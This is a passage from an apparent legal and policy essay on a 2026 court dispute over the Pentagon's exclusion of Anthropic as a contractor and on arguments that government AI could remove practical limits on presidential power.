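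Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two statutes. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority would treat a contractor as a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

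The majority in effect reads the government's argument about reliability into the statute. Henderson's objection is strong, because commercial software licenses routinely limit what customers may do. The difference in wording also can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found unlawful retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had not violated any constitutional limit.

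Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative history pointed to different threats. The full court has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to rehear this case. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November.

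Endrias and Rozenshtein were right about § 3252, largely for the reasons they gave, but so far they have been wrong about the overall result, since the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic. They had set aside the 2018 Act because, by their account, it required 30 days' notice, but Hegseth invoked it on urgent grounds and acted immediately. They had also written that even a court inclined to defer on national security would notice the contradictions in the government's position, but two of the three judges in Washington deferred.

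### When the government runs the AI

In the Anthropic dispute, a company refused what the government wanted. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) was more worried about AI that does whatever the president wants. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. No president has had that control in practice, because the branch has around two million civilian employees and the White House can follow only a tiny part of their work. DiNapoli (2026), in a reply to the lecture, quotes its claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional".

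Near-perfect automated enforcement would be an example of what he means. Legislatures pass many rules on the assumption that officials will have time to enforce only some of them. If software could detect every mistake on every tax return, a president who wanted to punish critics would have a legal reason to pursue almost any of them, without needing any new power.

The word "always" is too strong. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, and in February 2026 it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. But in both cases the president had issued a public order that someone could challenge. Courts are much less useful against thousands of small decisions that each look routine, and an AI system could bring those decisions into line with a president's wishes.

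If the limits that matter are practical, new laws will help most when they create new practical obstacles. The engineering safeguards that O'Keefe and colleagues want studied, such as automatic compliance with court orders, could do this. But the executive branch buys and configures its own software, and a president who wanted an obedient system would have no reason to ask for those safeguards, so Congress would have to require them.

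Vendors are a weaker safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives vendors more to lose by refusing. In February, Rozenshtein wrote that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI, and that the dispute had arisen because Congress had not done so.

His fear of presidential power also complicates his 2024 case for preemption. A federal AI regulator would probably belong to the executive branch, as it would under all three bills before Congress. If federal law also displaced the states' rules, a president who controlled the regulator would face one less independent check.
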